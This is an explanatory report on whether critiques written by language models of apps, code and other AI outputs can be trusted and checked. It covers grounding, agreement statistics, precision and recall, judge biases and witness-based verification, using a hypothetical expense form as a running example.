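# How far language models' critiques of systems can be trusted and checked

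## What an automated critique claims and how a claim can be checked

Companies and researchers now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to review app screens, source code, documents and the work of other AI systems. The model writes a critique, which is an assessment of what is wrong with the system. Most critiques contain several findings, each a separate claim that can be true or false regardless of the others. Anyone with the page open can check in a minute a finding such as "The error message does not say which field failed." The finding "This overwhelms users" is a broad evaluative claim, meaning that it states an overall effect without naming the feature that causes it. Broad claims are much harder to check, partly because of how models come to write them.

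### How a model comes to write a critique

A model has only the material it is given. In *Investigating Multimodal Large Language Models to Support Usability Evaluation*, Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2025) gave six models a screenshot, a short description of the app, a persona (an imagined user with a role and a goal, such as a teacher who wants to create a quiz) and one criterion to judge by. They told each model to act as a usability expert and give an explanation of at most two sentences. In *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) replaced the screenshot with a video of a person doing a task. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o assess interfaces from their source code. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent do a task on live websites and then estimate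 how demanding the same task would be for a person. A model that reviews another AI system often gets logs, which record step by step what that system did.

The input limits which problems a critique can correctly identify. *Towards LLM-Based Usability Analysis for Recommender User Interfaces* (2025) acknowledges that its screenshots cannot show what appears when the user hovers or clicks, and the models in the 2025 screenshot study often missed problems of interaction and timing. Video helps with some of these, such as a missing loading indicator after a click, but it shows only what one user did. A software engineer who rated the output of the video study objected to a finding that the app did not validate a code typed by the user. The person in the recording had typed a correct code, so the recording could not show whether the app would reject an incorrect one.

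The instructions in most usability prompts borrow from heuristic evaluation, in which an expert checks an interface against a short list of principles, without users. The usual list is Jakob Nielsen's set of ten, which *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025) reproduces. It includes visibility of system status, error prevention, and aesthetic and minimalist design. In the video study, Lubos and colleagues ran a separate prompt for each heuristic and added a question to explain it, such as whether users can easily undo or exit unwanted actions. The prompt also told the model not to make assumptions, but the model evidently still made one about the typed code.

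An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares the work of systems, or marks it as pass or fail. According to *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a judge's prompt typically contains an instruction and a criterion, and sometimes a definition of the criterion, worked examples, a reference answer and a request to explain the score. The criteria and their definitions together form a rubric.

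An automated critique gives a verdict, usually with a rationale (the reason for the verdict) and often a severity or a proposed fix. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave models a written requirement and a short Python program, and asked for only a yes or no, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and corrected code. Several of the five models rejected more correct programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation and corrected code. Human evaluators commonly rate severity from 0 (not a problem) to 4 (catastrophic), but when Lubos and colleagues asked their model for grades, many issues got the same one, so they had it rank the issues instead.

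In the video study, ten prompts, one per heuristic, produced many duplicate findings. A program therefore grouped findings that were close in meaning, and the model merged each group into one concise problem statement, under an instruction to avoid repeating examples. The engineers who rated the results found them clear on the whole but often complained that they were too general. For example, one finding about a page with numerous input fields did not identify which field was at fault. The merging prompt could easily have turned several specific remarks into one broad one, but nobody tested whether it caused the problem.

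### The expense form

Suppose a language model reviews a company's web form for reimbursing employees' travel costs, and the review includes the claim that the form "overwhelms users and imposes high cognitive load". Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once.

As it stands, the finding gives a reader nothing to look at. It combines a claim about the form, a claim about people and a claim that one produces the other, and it leaves the claim about the form blank. To check it, someone first has to fill in the blank. Say the model, when asked, points to the fact that the form shows all 28 of its fields on one page. The three parts then look like this:

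| Part of the claim | In the expense form | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Observable feature | The form shows all 28 fields on one page | A count gives fewer, or the page hides most fields until the employee picks a type of expense |
| Predicted effect on people | Employees find the form mentally demanding and make mistakes in it | Employees complete their claims with few mistakes and rate the mental demand as low |
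| Causal claim | Showing the 28 fields together produces the demand | A version with the same fields, a few at a time, turns out just as demanding |

Researchers in human-computer interaction drew this distinction long before language models. In *Damaged Merchandise?*, a review of experiments on usability methods, Gray and Salzman (1998) observed that inspection starts from an interface's features and tries to predict problems, while user testing starts from problems and looks for the features that caused them. They argued that designers can connect the two, but that the connection "cannot be assumed". Claims analysis makes the connection explicit by treating each design claim as a hypothesis about a feature's good and bad effects on users. *Tailoring Claims Analysis to the design and deployment of digital libraries*, by Keith, Blandford and Fields, adapts the method for library software.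 In one of its examples, a form for sharing web links, automatic completion saves the user effort, but a user who cannot review the result may not understand what has happened. The developers in that project found it easy to state what they had intended a feature to do and much harder to work out its consequences for users.

A critique can describe a real feature of a system but wrongly predict its effect. In *Reconditioned Merchandise* (Cockton, Woolrych and Hindmarch, 2004), groups of students inspected a local transport website. For each problem, they reported a description, the difficulties users were likely to have, the context and the assumed cause. One group predicted that a change in background colour might confuse people, but in the user tests nobody commented on the colour or was confused by it. Such a test is fair only if the predicted problem has a chance to occur, so Cockton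 and colleagues recommend putting users into the situation where the analyst expects trouble. For the expense form, that means testing with employees who have real receipts and a claim complicated enough to need most of the fields.

Testing the causal claim requires comparing versions of the system, and reviewers leave this claim untested more often than any other. Gray and Salzman describe two experiments by R. W. Bailey and associates on an interface called MANTEL. In the first, heuristic evaluation had identified 29 problems. The experimenters built one version that fixed all 29 and another that fixed only two problems they had seen users run into. Users completed the tasks faster with the two-fix version than with the original, and the version with all 29 fixes was no faster than the version with two. The second experiment, with a graphical interface and 43 identified problems, had the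 same result. Only five people used each version, and total task time was the only measure, so smaller benefits could have gone undetected. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that every plausible fault on a list causes trouble for users.

The direction of an effect is also not always obvious. *Design principles to Increase Technology Self-efficacy for Older Australians* (2026) warns that dense screens raise cognitive load for older users, but that removing too many elements does too, because people have to think harder about functions they can no longer see. This is design guidance, not an experiment, but it applies directly to the expense form. Spreading 28 fields over seven pages might make the form worse.

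### What "overload" can mean

The company's expense system could be overloaded in three unrelated senses. Employees might face more information than they can handle, a language model that reads the attached receipts might get more text than it can take in, and the server might receive more expense claims than it can process on the last afternoon of the month. If a critique mentions "overload" or "high load" without specifying the sense, a reader can end up measuring the wrong thing.

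A claim that a system overwhelms people can mean several things. The critique categories in *UICrit* (2024), a project on automated design feedback, include cluttered layouts and repetitive information that overwhelms the user. Kuo and colleagues distinguish cognitive load, an idea about working memory from educational psychology, from workload, an engineering term for the burden a person perceives in accomplishing a task. Researchers estimate both from people's performance, bodily signals or questionnaires such as NASA-TLX, on which people rate a task on six scales after doing it.

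A model's limit is its context, the amount of material it can process at one time, measured in tokens (small chunks of text or image). Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the now outdated model in the video study, sampled one frame per second at 258 tokens a frame. A five-minute recording used 77,400 tokens and an hour used about 929,000, which still fitted. Counting tokens shows whether the material fits, but not whether the model's answers get worse well before the limit. Testing that requires asking the same questions with more and more surrounding material and scoring the answers.

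For a server, the relevant figures are requests per second, response time and the share of requests that fail. Engineers raise the traffic until one of these exceeds an agreed limit.

None of these measurements can replace another. A form with 28 fields may exhaust the person filling it in, even though its labels are a trivial amount of text for a model and no burden for a server.

### Grounding, reliability and validity

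Grounding is the link from a finding to the particular parts or behaviour of the system that support it. In interface reviews, the link can be a location or a description precise enough to follow. The *UICrit* project asked models for the coordinates of a box around the part of the screenshot that each comment concerned. *Generating Automatic Feedback on UI Mockups with Large Language Models* (2024) includes a finding that a profile picture in the header and a profile icon in the footer probably open the same page, with a suggestion to remove one. A reader can find both elements and decide whether to agree. In *Usability problem reports for comparative studies* (2008), which concerns human evaluators, Vermeeren and colleagues similarly valued methods that let others trace a finding back to the original observation.

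Code reviews by language models can be as vague as "overwhelms users". When the models in Jin and Chen's experiments rejected correct programs, nearly half of their rationales (2,018 of 4,190) alleged faulty logic in general terms, often without an input on which the program supposedly returned the wrong answer. Running the program on such an input could prove the allegation wrong.

An evaluation is reliable to the extent that repeating it, with the same evaluator or a different one, gives the same result. An evaluator can be more reliable on some judgments than on others. Platt found GPT-4o fairly consistent about whether a usability problem was present, but its severity ratings matched exactly only 56% of the time. Grounding does not guarantee reliability. In Vermeeren and colleagues' work, different laboratories did not agree more when they used a shared procedure for tracing findings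 to observations.

Validity is how far a result reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow an account of measurement from political science, in which one defines a concept, chooses criteria to represent it, and uses them to produce a score. For the expense form, the concept might be the mental demand of filing one claim, the criterion a line in the judge's rubric about visual clutter, and the score "high". Each step can go wrong. Clutter may be a poor proxy for mental demand, and the judge may misapply the criterion. Chehbouni and colleagues also stress that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted in a particular context, not of the measuring tool, so a judge's good results on text summaries don't show that its scores for forms are valid.

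Critiques can be highly reliable but have low validity. A model that labeled every form with more than 20 fields as overwhelming would give the same verdict on every run, and so would a second copy of the model. That verdict could still be wrong for employees who file the same claim every week and know the form by heart.

### Counting right and wrong findings

A false finding is a reported defect that the system does not have. A missed defect is a real one that the critique does not report. Two ratios summarise them:

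Precision = true findings ÷ all findings reported

Recall = real defects reported ÷ all real defects in the system

Suppose the expense form has 15 real defects and the review lists 10 findings, of which 6 are true and concern 6 different defects. Precision is 6/10, or 60%, and recall is 6/15, or 40%. A more cautious review with only two findings, both true and about different defects, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 13%. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a test of code review over several rounds, reports that Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 made similarly conservative predictions and had consistently low recall. Many papers combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. F1 is 48% for the longer review and 24% for the cautious one.

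Recall is hard to measure because it requires a complete list of real defects, and nobody has one for an ordinary system. Human experts also miss many defects. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025) cites an early experiment in which a single evaluator found between 20% and 50% of the usability problems in an interface.

One way to check critiques is to plant known defects in the material under review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with five planted errors in each. The reviewing models returned a list of findings, each with a location, a description, a severity and a type, and a program matched these to the planted errors by location and keywords. This method gives an exact denominator for recall, but it can understate precision because a genuine flaw that nobody planted counts as a false finding.

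The other way is to use the problems that users run into as the list. Gray and Salzman describe a case study by John and Mashyna in which an analyst used a cognitive walkthrough, stepping through tasks to predict where users would get stuck. The analyst predicted 18 problems that a user test could have revealed, the user test revealed 37, and two were on both lists. If only the problems revealed by the test count as real, precision was 11% and recall was 5%. But the 16 unconfirmed predictions may include real problems that these users didn't run into. Nielsen made that argument about his own method after user tests confirmed 17 of 40 core problems.

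Someone has to decide when a finding matches a defect, and Lavery, Cockton and Atkinson (1997) argued in *Comparison of evaluation methods using structured usability problem reports* that researchers were doing this without enough rigour. Loose matching favours broad claims. A lenient matcher would count almost any trouble an employee had with a form as confirming "The form overwhelms users", even though that claim is too vague to predict any particular problem.

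Published error rates can be hard to compare because researchers define "positive" in opposite ways. Song counts a reported error that matches no planted error as a false positive, in the everyday sense of a false alarm. Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive case, since their model answers "yes" when a program meets the requirement. In their tables, a false finding is a false negative, and a buggy program that the model accepted is a false positive. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) follows the same convention. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) studies models that sort the warnings of older bug-finding tools. It also reports precision and recall for identifying false alarms, so a high score on these measures means that the model is good at recognising warnings to discard. It uses FPR to mean "false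 positive reduction", while Jin and Chen use it for the false-positive rate, where lower is better. In older usability research, Cockton and colleagues use "validity" for what this report calls precision and "thoroughness" for recall.

People who rely on automated critiques hold four different views of what makes one trustworthy. Some trust a judgment when repeated runs, other models and human experts agree on it. Others think such agreement is too easy to get, and want each finding to come with a witness, meaning material such as a failing test or a recording that lets another party confirm it. A third group treats findings as leads for someone else to sort, because a wrong one takes little effort to dismiss. Finally, some researchers hold that claims about workload, like the one about the expense form, can be established only by measuring people, because workload is something people experience.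 Much of the disagreement is about how often findings are false and how much work the false ones cause, whether a model can judge human workload without users, and whether a given critique depends on the system it describes or would read much the same for another one.

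## The view that consistent, shared judgments show reliability

A company that held this view would test a language model's review of its expense form by having the model repeat the review several more times and showing the same form to usability experts. If the model criticized the 28 fields on one page every time, and the experts did too, the company would act on the finding.

One argument for this view is that nobody can look up whether a menu is confusing, so trained people's judgment is the usual standard. A model that matches it does work the company would otherwise pay an expert to do. Repeated runs can also reveal errors, because when two runs give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. If two runs disagree on 16% of questions, their average error rate is therefore at least 8%, whatever the right answers are. This check requires only one more run, without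 users, experts or a list of real defects.

### How far human experts agree

Expert judgment is a less consistent standard than it sounds. In *The evaluator effect*, Hertzum and Jacobsen (2003) reviewed eleven studies in which several people evaluated the same interface with the same method. They measured agreement between two evaluators as the number of problems both found, divided by the number at least one of them found. Average agreement ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies. Both experienced evaluators and novices disagreed, and they disagreed about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. In an earlier study by Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, four evaluators found 93 problems in total, and only one evaluator found each of 46% of them.

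Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute the evaluator effect (different evaluators finding different problems in the same system) to vague goals, vague procedures and criteria so loose that almost anything can count as a usability problem. They recommend using several evaluators, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

It would be unfair to demand that a model agree with an expert more closely than a second expert would. But if one expert's failure to mention a problem is such weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist, then a model's agreement or disagreement with that expert is also weak evidence about the model's reliability.

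### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the simplest measure of consistency among evaluators who answer the same fixed questions. It is the share of questions on which they give the same answer. In Platt's test, GPT-4o judged in three separate sessions whether each of 30 websites had a problem under each of Nielsen's ten heuristics, a total of 300 yes-or-no questions per session. The answers from any two sessions matched about 84% of the time.

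That figure flatters the model, because two evaluators who report problems nearly everywhere will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each session reports a problem on 80% of the questions, which is close to the rate in Platt's data. If the sessions shared nothing except that habit, both would say "problem" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both would say "no problem" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is then 68%, and

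κ = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 ÷ 0.32 = 0.5

So the sessions achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For ordered ratings such as severity, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats a 2 versus a 3 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 versus a 4.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

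α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

It handles any number of evaluators, missing answers and different kinds of scale. With two evaluators and unordered categories, it gives practically the same value as kappa.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. According to *Beyond Consensus*, LLM judges recognise more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. If 90% of the outputs in a batch were valid, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right 89% of the time but have a kappa of only about 0.25.

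### What GPT-4o repeated from one session to the next

In Platt's study, kappa for the presence of a problem was between 0.47 and 0.53, depending on the two sessions compared. For severity, weighted kappa averaged 0.63. Platt found that 56% of severity ratings matched exactly. The published totals for each rating imply that chance alone would produce about 27%, so unweighted kappa would be roughly 0.4. The weighted figure is higher because most disagreements were small.

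Agreement is weaker on individual heuristics than overall. Average kappa was 0.47 for error prevention but only 0.08 for both help and documentation and consistency and standards. The mean across all ten heuristics is about 0.25, half the overall value. Each heuristic's figure rests on only 30 sites, and kappa is erratic when nearly every answer is the same. Still, there is a plausible reason for the gap. If GPT-4o reports problems under some heuristics on almost every site and under others less often, two sessions will agree partly because they share that tendency, even if the particular site had little influence on either. Testing this requires changing the site, which a later section discusses.

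Platt also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.0002. The abstract connects the near-zero alpha with severity, but the paper's table gives it for the presence of a problem. The paper says this is no calculation error, and explains it by alpha being conservative about unbalanced answers and small differences between sessions. The arithmetic doesn't support that. Fleiss's kappa, a version for three or more evaluators, came out at 0.500 on the same data, and it corrects for unbalanced answers in the same way as alpha. For complete yes-or-no data the two differ only by a small adjustment for the number of ratings, here 900:

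α = 1 − (1 − 0.500) × 899/900 ≈ 0.5006

So alpha should have agreed with the kappas, and the published value is almost certainly a mistake. Swapping the table's rows and columns, for example, would produce a value this close to zero, because the program would treat the 300 questions as evaluators and the three sessions as the items they rated. Whatever the cause, the near-zero alpha is no reason to think GPT-4o is less consistent than the kappas suggest.

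All of these figures compare GPT-4o with itself. Platt says they do not show that the findings are correct, and recommends a comparison with experts as the next step.

### How GPT-4o's findings compared with experts'

*Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* compared GPT-4o with human specialists on a Brazilian public website with maps and data about mineral production. The three specialists had inspected the site together for an earlier study and listed 66 problems. The researchers gave GPT-4o 20 screenshots, one at a time, and it returned 111 reports.

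Researchers made several judgments to get from those reports to the published result. One researcher grouped reports that described the same problem and a second checked the grouping, which removed 43 duplicates. The same two then decided which of the remaining 68 were real problems, and rejected 27. Finally, one researcher compared the 41 accepted reports with the experts' list, a third reviewed the matches, and two others settled the disagreements. They found 14 matches, or 21.2% of the experts' 66 problems. The other 27 of the 41 accepted reports described problems that were not on the experts' list.

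GPT-4o and the panel agreed on 14 of 93 distinct problems, or 15% by Hertzum and Jacobsen's measure. Including the rejected reports lowers the figure to 12%. Both figures fall near the bottom of the range for two human evaluators. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o was compared with a panel of three instead of one person, and it saw only still images.

Some of the 14 matches are generous. The researchers paired "Dense side menu without clear organization" with an expert's complaint that the filters by region and state do not make sense. They paired "Lack of action confirmation" with an expert's question about which map layers a user can mark as favourites. Only two of the 14 pairs share a heuristic, and only six have the same severity. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o and experts rate severity similarly, but they base this on the overall spread of ratings in the two lists, which can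 be the same even when GPT-4o and the experts differ on which problems are major.

The researchers rejected reports for three reasons: they disagreed that the problem existed, a screenshot could not have shown it, or the report was too general to check. They rejected "High cognitive load" as too general but kept "Information overload in the side panel", which names a location. They also rejected a report called "Lack of confirmation of actions" after accepting a similar-sounding one about action confirmation. The two may have concerned different screens, but a reader could not tell from the labels alone why the researchers treated them differently. The researchers filtered only GPT-4o's list this way. They used the experts' list, already reviewed in the earlier study, as the reference, and nobody tested the new problems with users.

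*Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* reached a much more favourable result for GPT-4. The researchers gave it screenshots of a rental app and a language-learning app, and hired five experienced designers to evaluate each. GPT-4 found more of the problems than the five designers combined:

| | Rental app (133 problems) | Language app (113 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97 (73%) | 87 (77%) |
| Five designers combined | 76 (57%) | 71 (63%) |
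| Average single designer | 24 (18%) | 19.4 (17%) |

The percentages depend on how the researchers built the list of problems. They pooled the findings of GPT-4, the designers and five trained research assistants, merged duplicates, rated each issue's severity, and excluded those rated 0 (not a problem). Every GPT-4 finding they accepted therefore lengthened the list, and counted as a miss for the designers if none of them had mentioned it. The prompt also required at least two problems for each heuristic, so GPT-4 had to report something even where the design was fine.

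GPT-4's thoroughness also produced more false positives, with the researchers coding 95 of its issues as not being problems, against nine of the designers'. Over both apps, GPT-4's precision was 66% and the designers' was 94%. One first author did the initial coding, and three researchers then agreed on the ratings. The description of this procedure does not mention hiding which issues came from the model.

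Even so, the overlap between model and people was larger than on the mineral website. Based on the counts in the table, GPT-4 and the combined designers shared at least 40 problems in the rental app and 45 in the language app, so their agreement was at least 30% and 40%, respectively. This is partly because five people find more problems than one. There is good reason to use GPT-4 here to suggest extra problems for human review, but not to act on everything it finds.

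The researchers also repeated the evaluation over three months in 2024 and from two accounts, and report that about 94% of the first set of issues came up again. The counts for the rental app are hard to reconcile, because they report that 171 of 182 issues recurred, but 182 is the total from all sources and GPT-4 listed only 140 different issues. The share of real problems that GPT-4 found is a safer guide to stability. It was 73% at first, and later 70% and 71% on the two accounts.

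Both comparisons used models that are now far behind the best. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) examines another inspection method and warns that a model good at finding the best path through an interface may not reproduce the trouble people have with it. More recent evidence on how well models judge comes mostly from outside usability. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges that pick the better of two answers. On JudgeBench, a test set in which one answer is objectively correct, kappa rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.606 for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, and reached 0.875 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, where the standard is human preference, the two OpenAI models scored almost the same (0.451 and 0.457). A usability review contains both kinds of judgment. Newer models are probably much better at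 noticing that an error message names the wrong field, but their agreement with experts about clutter may have improved much less.

### Judges that are consistently wrong

The main objection to this view is that a judge can make the same mistake every time. Norman and colleagues looked for such judges by repeating each comparison several times and swapping the order of the two answers. Alibaba's small model Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992 across identical runs. But it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

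On JudgeBench, repeatability was a poor guide to accuracy. Qwen 3 8B was again the most repeatable judge, with an alpha of 0.979, but its kappa with the correct answers was 0.289. GLM-5, the least repeatable, had an alpha of 0.840 and a kappa of 0.596, so choosing the more repeatable of the two would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

However, only two of the judges combined very high repeatability with severe position bias, and Claude Opus 4.6 was both repeatable and accurate. The study ran every model with its reasoning switched off or cut to a minimum, so the results may not hold for models used normally. A review of a single form doesn't compare two answers, so position bias can't arise there, though other fixed habits can.

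Another headline result of the study is that percent agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which explains only part of it. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.775, not the roughly 0.48 they report. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which they exclude from the percentages and appear to include in the kappas. Correcting for chance is still good practice, but it lowers a judge's apparent skill by less than the study suggests.

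Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time, but if they all go wrong on the same questions, the majority is no more accurate than one judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) repeatedly sampled individual models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between a model's errors. For the smallest of these models, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of different models also did worse than independent errors would predict. Agreement among three models that a form overwhelms users is therefore much weaker evidence than three separate observations.

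Yang and colleagues also found that replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the largest as the judge raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 68%, but lowered it from 78% to 77% on another test set, PandaLM. If the company's review tool gets a new model and next month's report has fewer complaints about the expense form, the form may not have improved. Running the new model on the old version of the form would help show whether the drop came from the form or the model.

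Agreement with human labels can also mislead. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that judges blind to the quality being assessed could still reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) adds that a judge can match people's scores overall without finding the same cases difficult, which matters to anyone who relies on single verdicts. A judge may also fail to follow its own criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a judge's overall verdict its rubric scores explain, and found severe inconsistencies on a widely used benchmark.

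*A Judge Should Know What Changed* argues that reliability and validity place no bound on each other. That is too strong when a judge simply repeats a yes-or-no verdict on the same case, because runs that contradict each other can't all be right. Failing a repeat test therefore counts against a judge, though passing one proves little.

### Using consistency as an entry test

A more careful version of the view allows for this asymmetry. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) test a judge's consistency first and compare it with people only if it passes. They vary the prompt rather than just rerunning it, making small changes that keep its meaning, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, and check whether the scores hold steady.

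Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi and colleagues use it to separate the quality of the thing under review from the behaviour of the prompt:

P(score of k or higher) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the quality of one item, such as a summary or an image. The parameter a measures how sharply a version of the prompt distinguishes good items from bad ones, and b is the quality at which a score of k or higher becomes more likely than not. Each version of the prompt has its own a and set of b values, but all versions share the same θ for each item, so a change in scores between versions can be attributed to the prompt.

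A judge has to pass two checks. One looks at how widely the estimated quality varies among items with the same score, and requires this to differ by less than 10% between versions of the prompt. The other is called marginal reliability:

ρ = variance of estimated quality ÷ (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty of the estimates)

Choi and colleagues want ρ above 0.7 and read a low value as a sign that the model lacks the basic ability to judge. If a model passes, they compare its ratings with human ratings to see how wide a range of quality each side perceives and whether the model is systematically stricter or more lenient.

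Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects to that reading of ρ because its value depends on the items as well as the judge. If a judge scores a varied set of forms, with a quality variance of 0.7 and an average uncertainty of 0.3, ρ is 0.7 ÷ 1.0, or 0.7. If the same judge scores a set with half the variance and the same uncertainty, ρ falls to 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or 0.54. The drop occurs because the forms are more alike, not because the judge is worse.

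Zhu demonstrates the problem using KR-20, an older statistic that measures how far the lines of a checklist tend to be met or missed together. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-line checklist, so that the correct verdict on every line was known. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 answers and got 4.72% of their lines wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have had an equally mediocre score. In simulations that held the judge's error rate fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how alike the answers were.

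Zhu objects to a fixed pass mark for a ratio that the choice of items can raise or lower, not to the idea of an entry test. Zhu considers changing the wording of the instruction a proper way to learn about a judge, and a better one than repeating a single prompt, which shows only the randomness in the model's output. By that standard, Platt's three sessions tested the weaker kind of consistency.

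To check whether a judge is right, Zhu recommends counting its errors in each direction against known answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the points that an answer had left out and rejected only 0.1% of those it contained. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. The task was easy because the answers repeated the checklist sentences word for word, so a real review would probably produce more errors. But users can still learn from the counts which kind of error the judge makes more often and which lines to rewrite, which they could not learn by rerunning the judge.

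## The view that each finding needs evidence another party can confirm

Developers who receive a bug report usually ask how to reproduce the bug before they try to fix it. People who hold this view apply the same rule to language models' critiques, and count a finding only if it comes with evidence that someone other than the critic can confirm. If a model reports that the expense form loses an attached receipt when the employee presses the back button, it has to supply the steps or a recording. They don't accept agreement from five other models as a substitute, and they don't count a claim like "The form overwhelms users" until somebody attaches evidence to it.

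The main argument for the rule is that people can often check a single alleged error even when the whole system is too large or difficult for them to assess. The rule also offers some protection against a judge that makes the same mistake on every run, because repeating an unfounded claim doesn't produce evidence such as a recording of the fault.

### What makes a critique valid

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, give the rule a formal definition. They want to compare models on mathematics that is too hard for people to grade. Someone who can't follow a 50-page proof may still be able to confirm that one particular step in it fails. They define a critique as a claim together with a witness, which a checker then examines:

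Check(w; q, a, B) = upheld, rejected or unresolved

Here q is a question, a is an answer to it, w is the witness and B is the checker's fixed budget, such as an hour of work. The critique is valid if the result is "upheld". In a software review, q would be what the system is supposed to do, and a would be the system itself.

A critic can make three types of claim, each with its own kind of witness:

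| Type of claim | A witness in mathematics | A comparable witness for the expense form |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect: the answer contains a specific error | A counterexample to an intermediate result that the proof relies on | An expense dated next month, which the form accepts although company rules forbid it |
| Ill-posed: the question itself is faulty | Two readings of the question that lead to different answers | Two company rules, one requiring a receipt for every expense and the other exempting taxi fares |
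| Obscure: nobody can check the answer within the budget | A major step that the proof asserts without justification | A total in euros for a hotel bill in yen, with no exchange rate |

The obscurity claim is useful for system reviews because it lets a critic object that something is impossible to check. But the critic still has to identify the gap, such as a missing exchange rate. Saying "the totals are confusing" would not be enough.

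A confirmed witness shows that the answer is wrong, but without one, the answer could contain an error that these critics missed or couldn't prove. Marro and colleagues therefore call a surviving answer "critique-resilient" and acknowledge that a stronger critic might still refute it.

In a test of the procedure, eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, wrote questions in 44 areas of mathematics and answered one another's questions. The model that wrote a question could accept an answer or submit a critique, which it could then debate with the model that had answered. A panel of the other models ruled on each critique, and people decided the cases where the panel was not unanimous. The panel upheld 566 critiques, rejected 10 and left 44 to people.

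The setting explains much of this success rate. GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of questions correctly, which left many real errors to report, and the critics could check and revise their own critiques up to five times before submitting them. A critic reviewing a well-made form has fewer real defects to find and more chances to raise false alarms.

Human checking also took a fair amount of expert time. The adjudicators, who had master's degrees or doctorates in computer science or mathematics, spent about 90 hours on it. If that covers all 186 claims they ruled on, including some from preliminary runs, each claim took nearly half an hour on average.

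Under the rules, a critique that makes several claims wins if at least one identifies a real error, even if another is false. That is reasonable in a contest between models, but a developer who has to fix the expense form needs a separate verdict on each finding.

### Tying a criticism to the claim it disputes

A checker first has to know what a finding is about. *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models can identify this for scientific papers, using 60 peer reviews of 41 papers rejected by NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Experts marked 168 passages in which a reviewer seemed to dispute a claim in the paper, but found the exact claim for only 120 of them.

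Ou and colleagues set three tasks for four models that are now outdated (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1). In one task, claim association, a model received one criticism, the paper and a list of the paper's claims, and picked up to three claims that the criticism disputed. On a shared set of reviews, every model agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another. Agreement among the experts was itself low, with an average F1 of 28.5% for choosing exactly the same claims.

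The second task was weakness labeling and editing. The models did well at the labeling, which meant sorting criticisms into types. For example, o1's labels for whether a criticism concerned novelty nearly always matched the expert's, with an alpha of 0.95. Ou and colleagues point out that the wording of a review often indicates the type.

The models did much worse at making the criticisms more specific. Two judges compared 20 originals with each model's rewrites, without knowing which was which. With o3-mini, they preferred the rewrite in 30% of cases and the original in 7.5%, but in another 17.5% the model had changed the meaning. With o1, they preferred the original more often than the rewrite. One reviewer had quoted a sentence from the paper and given its line number, and GPT-4o's version dropped both the number and the quotation marks, which would have made the criticism harder for a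 reader to check.

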